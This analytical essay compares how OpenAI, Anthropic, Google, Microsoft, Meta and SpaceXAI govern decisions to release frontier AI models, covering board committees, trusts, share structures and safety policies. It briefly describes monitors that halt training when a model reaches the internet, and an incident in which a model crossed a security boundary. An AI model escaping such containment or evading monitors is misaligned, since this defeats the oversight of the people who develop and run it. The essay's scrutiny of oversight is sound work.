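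While the pause was still on, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quoted the company as saying on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

This is the 2026 decision most likely to have been the SSC's, because it concerned a release, where the committee's authority is clearest, and went against the company's commercial interest. But it is unclear from the word "bar" who set the bar or who measured the model against it. Managers may have dropped GPT-6.1 Astra before the committee saw it. The committee may have refused it, or requested a test that produced a bad result. Or managers may have expected the committee to refuse and therefore not asked.

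If managers had scheduled a launch for late September and cancelled it after a committee meeting, that would be good evidence that the committee constrained OpenAI. But if OpenAI's safety staff had already recommended against release and the executives had agreed, the committee's approval of that decision would have been a formality.

### Stopping and restarting

OpenAI issued guidelines for training in September and broader rules covering research, internal use and release on 18 November. The November rules require a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

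No board committee can work at that speed, and it would be foolish to make engineers wait for one. But OpenAI had days or weeks to decide on each of its three restarts: its tests on 7 July, its largest training run on 28 August, and its paused training and evaluation on 1 October. Each time, the main facts were already in writing, and the people who had been waiting for their computers wanted them back. A director with no launch to run might well have judged the evidence more calmly than they did. There is no public sign that the SSC approved any of the restarts.

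OpenAI could require the committee's consent to restart a research run after a model has crossed a security boundary. Requiring it for every restart would be a nuisance, since runs stop and start constantly for ordinary reasons. Under the narrower rule, expensive chips would sit idle for perhaps two more days while the directors read the incident report, but the delay would be worth it if it prevented even one repeat of the 7 July incident.

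OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, around the time it published these rules and about seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1. The two decisions offer a rare chance to check how the company's standards work. If OpenAI explained which test GPT-6.1 had failed and how GPT-6.2 had passed it, outsiders could see whether the model had improved or OpenAI had changed its standards. They could then ask whether the SSC had examined the same evidence. Such an explanation would meet Christiano's standard of judging developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

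### What the agreements have produced

The restructuring agreements with California and Delaware were supposed to give the public some view of all this by requiring OpenAI's company to report at least once a year on progress towards its mission. The company had not yet published a report when the coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed compliance in early September, but the first was not due until around the anniversary of the restructuring in late October. The coalition asked for the report to cover the committee's part in the Hugging Face affair, each time the committee had required safeguards or delays, and its staff and funding. It also asked for numbers, so that readers could compare one year with the next.

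The coalition also asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's February contract with the Pentagon, which had attracted less attention. Military use surely falls within "safety and security" on Kolter's broad interpretation. If the committee never saw the contract, its approval right must be narrower than he suggested.

The agreements also promised staff to help the SSC and, by October, a second director outside the company's board. Christiano's appointment met the October deadline, but by September the nonprofit had still not announced any staff.

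Official investigators could learn far more than outside campaigners. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are in the best position, since the leaders of OpenAI's nonprofit and company have agreed to meet them regularly. Nothing about the content of those meetings is public. The attorneys general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. With the committee's minutes, they could quickly establish whether anyone told Kolter about the crashed server. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over alleged harm to people in the state, including children. That lawsuit could also involve the committee, because Kolter counts chatbots' effects on mental health as part of the committee's job, and lawyers may ask what the directors had read on the subject.

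The answers are more urgent because OpenAI plans to go public. Its finance chief told employees in August that this would happen in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked for confirmation that the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the share sale.

### A quiet committee or a compliant one

One interpretation of the year is that the SSC does a good deal of work out of public view. Kolter testified about two formal delays that OpenAI had not publicized, and they became known because Musk sued. Since the company did not disclose those interventions, its silence about the committee in August and September is weak evidence that the committee was inactive. There may have been further delays in the summer.

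The less charitable reading is that the committee approves what managers have already decided. After July, OpenAI badly needed to show that someone independent was in charge of safety. Crediting the SSC with the August pause or the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra would have been good publicity, and the company was publishing long accounts of its safeguards at the time. Yet its accounts of the August slowdown and the Astra release left the committee out. That omission is stronger evidence for this reading than OpenAI's earlier silence, when it had less to gain by mentioning the committee. The outdated framework also supports this reading, because a committee that was pressing managers hard would probably have noticed that the annual review was late.

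The evidence suggests that the committee constrains releases more than training and testing. It has made managers delay releases at least twice and probably more often, so it is not a rubber stamp. It may well have influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. There is no known case of the committee changing anything about training or testing, and it may not even ratify those decisions, because it may not hear about them. When OpenAI's employees restarted the tests on 7 July, they had no obligation to ask the committee first, as far as outsiders can tell.

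## Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the board and the founders' vote

OpenAI has a committee that can stop a release, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies mainly on an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has seats for five trustees, who own no stock in the company and elect four of its seven directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, control the vote for the other three.

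Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and its filings for the sale describe much of this arrangement. Formally, the trustees could replace most of the board, and the new directors could replace the chief executive. Neither the trustees nor the directors are publicly known to have stopped anything Anthropic's managers wanted to do.

### Five kinds of stock

Anthropic divides its votes among five classes of stock:

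| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
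| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, sets out these rights. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the founders' share works. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and the founders' Class A shares together make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock, and can do so without losing any of the 50.1 per cent.

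A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's, so public stockholders in effect decide. For example, if the founders deadlocked over a candidate for director whom 70 per cent of the public's votes opposed, 70 per cent of the Class F votes would count against the candidate too.

The founders' control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in their holding company. If Dario Amodei left, the other six would keep control. Once the founders lose control, the directors will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a republished Reuters report. That would slow any attempt by outside investors to take over the board.

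### The trustees

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic. Trustees serve one-year terms. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, thought this could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes him as calling the selection of five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

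Four of the Trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to head the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who also advises the US government on defence technology. Anthropic told investors that the Trust was meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four became known for work in that field. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees in 2023, did, and he now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

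Mowshowitz (2026), who often criticises AI developers, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Good governance skills may be enough for choosing directors, and Bernanke and Fontaine have spent their careers around people who make difficult decisions. Those skills are less reassuring now that Anthropic also asks the trustees to consider reports on what its models could do. Stubbs is used to weighing technical evidence, but the trustees would still need help from specialists who do not work for Anthropic's managers.

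The ban on owning stock removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but others remain. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. But a trustee who might later want to work at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Making trustees wait a year or two before joining the company would reduce the problem.

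Anthropic has also put about 5 per cent of its stock, worth some $70 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, into a Public Benefit Fund that will give money to philanthropic organisations. Two of the four trustees run nonprofits. Unless Anthropic rules out grants to those nonprofits, either trustee could be overseeing the company while hoping for a grant from its fund.

### What could weaken the Trust

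For years, critics worried that investors could overrule the trustees. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it, but outsiders could not check how large that majority had to be. A writer using the name loops examined Anthropic's certificate of incorporation in October and found no way to convert the Trust's stock into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops concluded that any way to dissolve the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Four days before Anthropic filed its registration statement, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version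 of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

The Trust's share does not expire, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as now letting the founders overrule the trustees if the employees support them. If he is right, the main threat to the Trust has moved from outside investors to the people it is supposed to check. Anthropic's employees have a lot of money at stake, as OpenAI's did when they backed Sam Altman in 2023.

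The employees' vote also protects the Trust, because the founders cannot weaken it alone. Many people joined Anthropic because they feared what AI might do, and they might refuse to support such a change. They would at least expect an explanation, and the dispute would probably become public.

As another safeguard, the Trust has a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers. With enough notice, trustees could question the directors before a decision or, in an extreme case, replace them.

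An empty board seat can weaken the Trust without any formal amendment. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority. By early October, one of the four board seats the Trust fills was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. The certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that set the two groups against each other. The trustees could fix this themselves by filling the seat promptly.

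### A safety committee with two members

Anthropic's board had no designated risk committee in 2025, but it has one now. According to KSL, the members of its safety and risk committee in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

The board also has a nominating and corporate governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, the company's president and chair of the board. Stock exchanges usually require all members of such a committee to be independent directors. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust can elect most of the board. The Trust is meant to be independent of management, but its power over the board is what allows a senior manager to sit on this committee. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, which oversees the accounts and must still be independent.

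The safety and risk committee is more independent than OpenAI's in one respect. The Trust chose both of its members, so the founders cannot vote them off the board. Narasimhan has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines, in an industry where companies routinely wait years for evidence of safety. But he also runs one of the world's largest drug companies, and neither he nor Liddell is an AI specialist. A committee of two can also lapse easily, as Pike River's did.

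The committee's powers are much less clear than its membership. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The full board can still instruct the chief executive, as any board can. The SSC has a written right to halt releases, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic's committee has a similar right.

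### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's main safety rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) has revised repeatedly:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Linked more capable models to stricter safeguards, which implied pausing training if the safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allowed six months between evaluations instead of three |
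| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the policy around published Risk Reports and safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for AI-accelerated research, and Anthropic's freedom to pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave the Trust regular briefings and a part in external reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons |

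Under version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, managers evaluated each model against thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the manager in charge of the policy, decided whether to deploy it. If they chose to deploy it, they first had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Trust. The directors and trustees therefore had a chance to object, but no formal vote. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it had to "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

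Version 3 gave them a vote in one situation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the board and the Trust must both approve a decision to proceed if it relies partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic's own models add to what already exists, and the company's Risk Reports assess it alongside the overall risk from AI. For example, if several rivals already sell models that can find flaws in banking software, one more may add little, even though the total danger is high.

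This is a sensible place for a veto, because a company in a race will always be tempted to argue that somebody else would have built the model anyway. But managers write the report, and if they conclude that the overall risk is acceptable, they do not need that argument and there is no vote.

Other parts of the policy give managers more discretion than before. The first version implied a duty to pause in some circumstances, while version 3.1 says Anthropic will "remain free" to pause development when it thinks this is appropriate. Mowshowitz takes the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

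Under version 2, the board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Trust. If Anthropic followed that rule in February, its directors agreed to the rewrite. That would have been a more important decision than almost any single release, since it changed the standard for all the later ones. It is not publicly known whether a director or trustee objected or obtained a concession. (Version 3.2 followed two months later and gave the Trust more power, which may have been one.)

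Under version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees can request an external review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Vale needed no such approval when it chose a certifier for the Brumadinho dam. Anthropic still draws up the list of reviewers, but it would have to explain a lenient choice to trustees who own no stock in the company.

Staff have been able to report suspected breaches of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* anonymously since version 2. Under another version, reports normally went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but complaints about that officer were to go to one or more directors. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something, such as a skipped test, might be a breach, without accusing anyone. Employees may avoid such channels out of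 fear, as Massey's miners did, so it would be useful for the directors to see how many questions and reports are made each year.

Anthropic has disclosed some breaches itself. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, which could make a model look less capable than it was. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. That is a fair reason, but a board should closely scrutinize any proposal to relax a rule the company has just broken.

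### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic instead invited around 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, to use it for defensive security work. Anthropic wanted them to repair important systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

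This was restraint, since Anthropic could have sold the model widely. But no director or trustee is publicly known to have asked for the restriction, and managers had reasons of their own to choose it. Dario Amodei was familiar with the approach because he was at OpenAI in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse. A limited release also impressed potential customers with the model's power. The Trust's right to regular briefings took effect three weeks after the announcement, though the trustees may well have heard about the model before then.

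The government soon influenced the release too. In June, Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported on its role in widening access (*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). To show that the board constrained this release, one would have to separate the board's influence from that of management and the government.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic's policy treats AI's acceleration of AI research as a danger in itself, because if AI does enough of the research, models could improve faster than people can test them. The policy's threshold is met when AI doubles the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years did between 2018 and 2024. Version 3.1 specifies that this means progress in AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of individual researchers.

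In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier form of the threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult", and it relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. In August it published a risk report that also addressed the question. METR, one of the research organisations that examined the Hugging Face attack, reviewed the report and concluded that it understated the acceleration. By late October, METR had raised doubts about the methods behind such reports, a subject covered in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

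METR published its own estimate on 5 November, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended registration statement that it had met its threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

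METR's estimate alone does not show that Anthropic had crossed the line. It covers well-specified tasks, which are easier for AI than open-ended ones, and it uses a later period for comparison than the policy does. But it suggests that the August report underestimated the pace of progress.

Directors and trustees can learn about this danger mainly from Risk Reports, so a report that understates it can mislead even those who read it in full. BP's directors had a similar problem with injury rates. But BP's outside panel came after the Texas City explosion, while METR challenged Anthropic's report within about three months and before any disaster. This is a strong argument for external review, and Anthropic deserves credit for sharing the data.

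It is not clear whether the trustees deserve any credit. Since April they had been able to request such a review and approve the reviewer. If they chose METR because they doubted the August report, this would be the best evidence so far that the Trust works. But Anthropic's managers may just as well have invited METR themselves. The threshold statement appeared in a document for investors, so it may instead reflect the wish of Anthropic's lawyers to avoid a lawsuit like the one over Vale's statements about its dams.

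Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers accelerate. That concern is reasonable, but the public cannot check the most important part of the assessment. The trustees and the safety and risk committee should read the full version, which they could do without helping a competitor, and Anthropic could say whether they have.

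The directors' next task will be harder. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Investors therefore have reason to welcome a development that the policy treats as a hazard. A director who wanted to slow it would be challenging the company's whole strategy, which is much harder than asking to delay a product launch by two weeks.

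### Choosing directors compared with refusing releases

Anthropic's case for the Trust starts with the law on public benefit corporations, which allows directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them answer to the public. Anthropic designed the Trust to give directors "accountability and incentives" to balance those interests against stockholders' at important moments.

Power over directors affects many more decisions than power over releases, because the board appoints the chief executive, approves budgets and sets executive pay. The board can also forbid a training run or limit what staff do with an unreleased model, which OpenAI's SSC may not be able to do. It can influence what managers propose, because they know the board will judge it. At Massey, the directors' decision to part with Don Blankenship mattered more than anything the safety committee is known to have done.

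This process is slow. If Anthropic's staff had to decide whether to restart tests after an incident, as OpenAI's did in July, the trustees would first have to hear about it and then persuade the directors to act or find new ones, and by then the tests would be over. The directors the Trust has already chosen could act much faster, since four of them could hold a call that evening. But somebody would have to tell them, and managers led by the founders make the daily decisions.

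The Trust's strongest power, dismissing the chief executive through the directors it chooses, may also be the hardest to use, as OpenAI's old board found when it dismissed Altman. If those directors dismissed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's other founders would still control 50.1 per cent of the general vote and might persuade employees to help them overrule the trustees.

Anthropic could combine the two approaches. If the Trust keeps its four seats filled, the directors it chooses could probably vote to give the safety and risk committee a right of approval over major releases and the riskiest training runs. They could also require managers to call the committee before restarting work after a serious incident. The founders would not normally vote on these changes as stockholders. Until the directors make such changes, Anthropic has a stronger way of choosing overseers than OpenAI, but its overseers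 have a less certain way to stop a particular model.

### Pressure from public stockholders

Public stockholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, and the company warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Meta and SpaceXAI also use some form of this arrangement. In the first two weeks of trading, no public stockholder is known to have campaigned for Anthropic to loosen its safety rules.

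Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the flotation and stood about 45 per cent above it by 4 December. Swings like these matter to employees who own stock, and those employees may one day vote on the Trust's future. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a company losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it. If the employees who care most about safety leave and new ones join mainly for the stock, the trustees could lose support without any change to their legal powers.

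Anthropic's spending plans may put more pressure on its directors than its stockholders do. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company has to pay for this computing power whether or not its next model is safe to sell, so a long delay in releasing the model could threaten its finances. The directors could have the most influence when managers first propose a contract for computing power, by asking whether Anthropic could still afford to hold back a model for six months.

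## Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI: who can stop a release

At Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI, managers decide whether to release an AI model. None is publicly known to have a board committee that can halt a release, as OpenAI does, or outside trustees who choose most of its directors, as Anthropic does. SpaceXAI is the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which acquired his AI developer, xAI, before filing to go public in 2026.

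| Company | Board committee | Stated remit | Power to halt a release | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (owned by Alphabet) | Risk and Compliance Committee | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks; AI "as needed" | None in its charter | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about 53% |
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Responsible AI, along with privacy, the environment, competition, trade and national security | None known | Nobody |
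| Meta | Audit and privacy committee; risk and strategy committee | Privacy, compliance and AI data practices; strategic business risks | None known | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% |
| SpaceXAI (part of SpaceX) | Audit committee, the only one that must be fully independent | No AI safety remit known | None known | Elon Musk, 85% when SpaceX filed |

### Google's directors and safety councils

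In October 2025 Alphabet split its audit and compliance committee in two. The new Risk and Compliance Committee has the same three members as the Audit Committee: Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, who all hold senior jobs in finance. The Risk and Compliance Committee met once in 2025, though its charter requires at least four meetings a year.

Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter gives these directors good access to information. They can investigate whatever they think necessary, see any record, question any employee and hire advisers at Alphabet's expense. Managers responsible for risk can contact them directly at any time. Pike River's directors had to rely on managers to pass on warnings, but Alphabet's could send their own expert to examine a model's test results.

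It is less clear that the committee's members consider this their job. The committee's charter does not mention AI and excludes any risk that the full board oversees directly. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board told stockholders that AI strategy and risk belong to the full board, with the committee helping "as needed". A committee member could reasonably assume that a dangerous model was the full board's responsibility, while the other directors assumed the committee was looking into it.

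Managers have a more definite role. In 2025 Google DeepMind, which develops Google's most capable models, described two internal councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, led by two executives, reviews projects against Google's AI principles. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from future systems. Under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised that year, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability needs a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release.

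On paper, people inside Google can withhold a model. But the framework lets the company choose which body decides, and neither council is publicly known to have refused a release that senior executives wanted. The full board could overrule the executives, but Page and Brin could then replace the directors. Neither founder has a majority alone, so if they disagreed about a release, the independent directors would be much more likely to keep their seats.

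### Microsoft's broad committee

Microsoft is the only one of the four that clearly puts responsible AI in a board committee's charter. The committee consists of independent directors, and no founder can outvote the other stockholders to remove them. Its members are therefore better placed to challenge the chief executive than their counterparts at Alphabet or Meta.

However, the committee oversees policies and programmes rather than individual launches, and it has to divide its time among AI, carbon emissions, antitrust and trade. The Milan study of sustainability committees found better results only where a committee had a narrow focus, so an AI subcommittee might help at Microsoft, particularly if it met before major releases.

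Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, gives the final decision on deploying a model to the executive officers in charge of AI governance or their delegates. Staff assess the model before and after adding safeguards, then recommend whether to deploy it. The executives or their delegates must consider whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk and whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do. The second requirement is useful because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

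A dispute over Microsoft's cloud business shows how an internal review can miss something important. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some services after finding evidence that supported a Guardian report that the unit was using them for surveillance of Palestinian civilians, GeekWire reported. An earlier company review had not found the misuse, according to *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), by the campaign group Investor Advocates for Social Justice. The case concerned a customer's conduct rather than a model's abilities, but directors who had relied on the first review would have been wrong about the misuse until journalists reported it.

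### Independent directors and a controlling stockholder

Eleven of the 12 directors elected to Meta's board in May 2026 count as independent, and the other is Zuckerberg. If a model seemed too dangerous to release, the independent directors could outvote him. They could also hire their own experts, as Massey's two new directors hired their own lawyers, or resign and explain why.

Zuckerberg's votes would matter afterwards, when the directors needed re-election. In *Meta AGM Results*, Mr. CorpGov recalculated the 2026 results without Zuckerberg's shares, assuming he had voted them all with the board. John Elkann, who had missed more than a quarter of his meetings in 2025, won 82.7 per cent of the votes but would have had 44.6 per cent without Zuckerberg's shares. Zuckerberg can apparently keep a director whom most other voters reject, and could just as easily remove one they support.

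Directors may also hope to work for the company. Dina Powell McCormick left Meta's board for a senior management job at the company, where she helps run its computing business. As with the trustee who joined Anthropic's management, there is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced her work as a director.

Meta reorganised its board committees in 2025. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the board oversaw Meta's development of frontier models, and its new risk and strategy committee considers "risk calibration" along with business opportunities. This committee could discuss a dangerous model, but might see it mainly as a risk to Meta's business. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, senior managers decide whether a model is ready for release or needs more tests or safeguards.

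SpaceX's directors have even less power. Under the rules in its listing documents, only a vote of its Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and Musk controls those shares. Fortune (2026) quoted a letter from investors pointing out that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can be dismissed only if he votes against himself. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, were able to dismiss Sam Altman, although he returned five days later.

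According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, Musk also elects a majority of the board through his Class B shares and the rest through his share of the combined vote. Like Anthropic, SpaceX is a controlled company, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026) cites a study that found that insiders hold a majority of board seats at only 3 to 4 per cent of large and medium-sized US companies. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, objected that Musk's special votes have no expiry date (CII (2026)).

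Some of the other directors have business ties that could make opposing a launch awkward. Antonio Gracias runs the investment firm Valor Equity Partners and has served on the boards of three other Musk companies, Tesla, Neuralink and The Boring Company. A summary of SpaceX's disclosures carried by WHBL showed about $9 billion of debt tied to Valor, along with AI infrastructure leases worth about $20.2 billion. Donald Harrison, whom SpaceX counts as independent, is an executive at Google, which might welcome a delay to a rival's model but has also invested in SpaceX.

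In August 2025 xAI published a risk management framework that made particular employees responsible for particular risks. But if Musk wants to release a model over their objections, no director has a secure enough seat to support them.

### Stockholder proposals

Investors have tried to strengthen oversight of AI through proposals at annual meetings. These votes are usually advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority. The table shows the share of votes in favour and, for 2026, an estimate of that share excluding the insiders' special shares at Alphabet and Zuckerberg's shares at Meta.

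| Proposal | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 without those shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: put AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | No vote | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.3% | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: commission an assessment of AI misinformation | No vote | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Meta: report on oversight of data used for AI | 9.9% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Microsoft: report on oversight of data used for AI | Over 13% | No result yet | Not applicable |
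| Microsoft: assess whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services | Over 26% | Vote due 8 December | Not applicable |

The estimates for Alphabet come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and, like those for Meta, assume that insiders always voted with the board.

The Alphabet proposal on AI oversight came closest to asking for a board safety committee. Its supporters, led by the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, wanted directors to review how Alphabet develops and deploys AI, particularly where it might affect human rights. According to SHARE (2026), the investor group that submitted the proposal, they were reacting partly to the October 2025 reorganisation, which removed civil and human rights from the committee's written duties.

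Alphabet's board replied that the full board already discussed AI regularly, that broad charters let committees adapt to new risks, and that its directors had "unmatched expertise" in technology and risk management. The claim of expertise is partly fair, since the board includes Google's two founders and John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University. But an oversight committee would examine the decisions of the founders and the chief executive, and none of the three sits on the Risk and Compliance Committee.

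This proposal seems unlikely to have influenced Alphabet before the vote, since it includes a complaint about the reorganisation that created the new committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests otherwise, on the grounds that Alphabet created the committee and then cited it in reply to the proposal.

Even without the special shares, almost nine in ten votes went against the proposal, so the founders' votes do not explain why it failed. An estimated 96 per cent of those same votes supported giving every Alphabet share an equal vote, a proposal that the insiders' shares did defeat. Outside investors were clearly willing to oppose the board on voting rights, but most did not do so on this proposal.

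In *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, gives a more convincing explanation for the low support for AI proposals. It thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. They may also worry about overloading audit committees. Alphabet's audit committee met 13 times in 2025, so if it had been given AI as well, it might have discussed the subject briefly rather than overseen it seriously. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026.

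Meta's board likewise opposed the proposal on AI data, saying that the company already had strong privacy and risk reviews and that its audit and privacy committee oversaw them. Microsoft's board recommended voting against all six outside proposals in 2025, including the two in the table. The human rights proposal is back on the ballot this December. Its sponsors say they hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, which is up from $80 million a year earlier but still a tiny part of the company.

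None of the proposals in the table would give directors the power to halt a release. They mostly ask for reports, which could help investors judge a board. Stockholder proposals may also become harder to make, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission has proposed repealing the federal rule on them (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). Microsoft has agreed to preserve its stockholders' right to make proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

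### What the scorecards measure

The 2025 comparison of 12 developers' safety frameworks found no board-level oversight of risk at any of the four companies. It looked only at what the companies had written down, so it would have missed an informal understanding that the board must see every major model, though such an understanding would be easier to abandon than a written rule when a launch is late.

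The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, publishes a broader *AI Safety Index*. Its December 2025 edition graded eight developers on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. No company scored above C+ overall. Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI and Meta each received a D. The index did not grade Microsoft.

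A company's overall grade is a poor guide to whether anyone there can stop a release. The governance category considers legal structure and whistleblower protections, which are relevant, but a developer can also raise its overall grade by publishing more test results. Even a high governance grade would not show that the directors had ever used their powers. A more useful scorecard would record who can refuse a release, who can dismiss that person, and how many releases that person has delayed.

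### Technical councils or directors

The best argument for leaving these decisions to managers is that they understand the models. A council of researchers can read raw test results, notice that an evaluator used a weak method and ask for a better test the same day. Its members work full time, so they can also examine training and internal use. Ferguson, Chávez and Washington would first need days of explanation, probably from the same researchers.

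Speed matters for safety as well as for profit. If a model already in use starts helping people break into hospitals, the company should be able to respond without waiting for three directors to meet. Even for a planned release, a technical council can intervene months earlier, when changing the model is much less disruptive than cancelling a launch.

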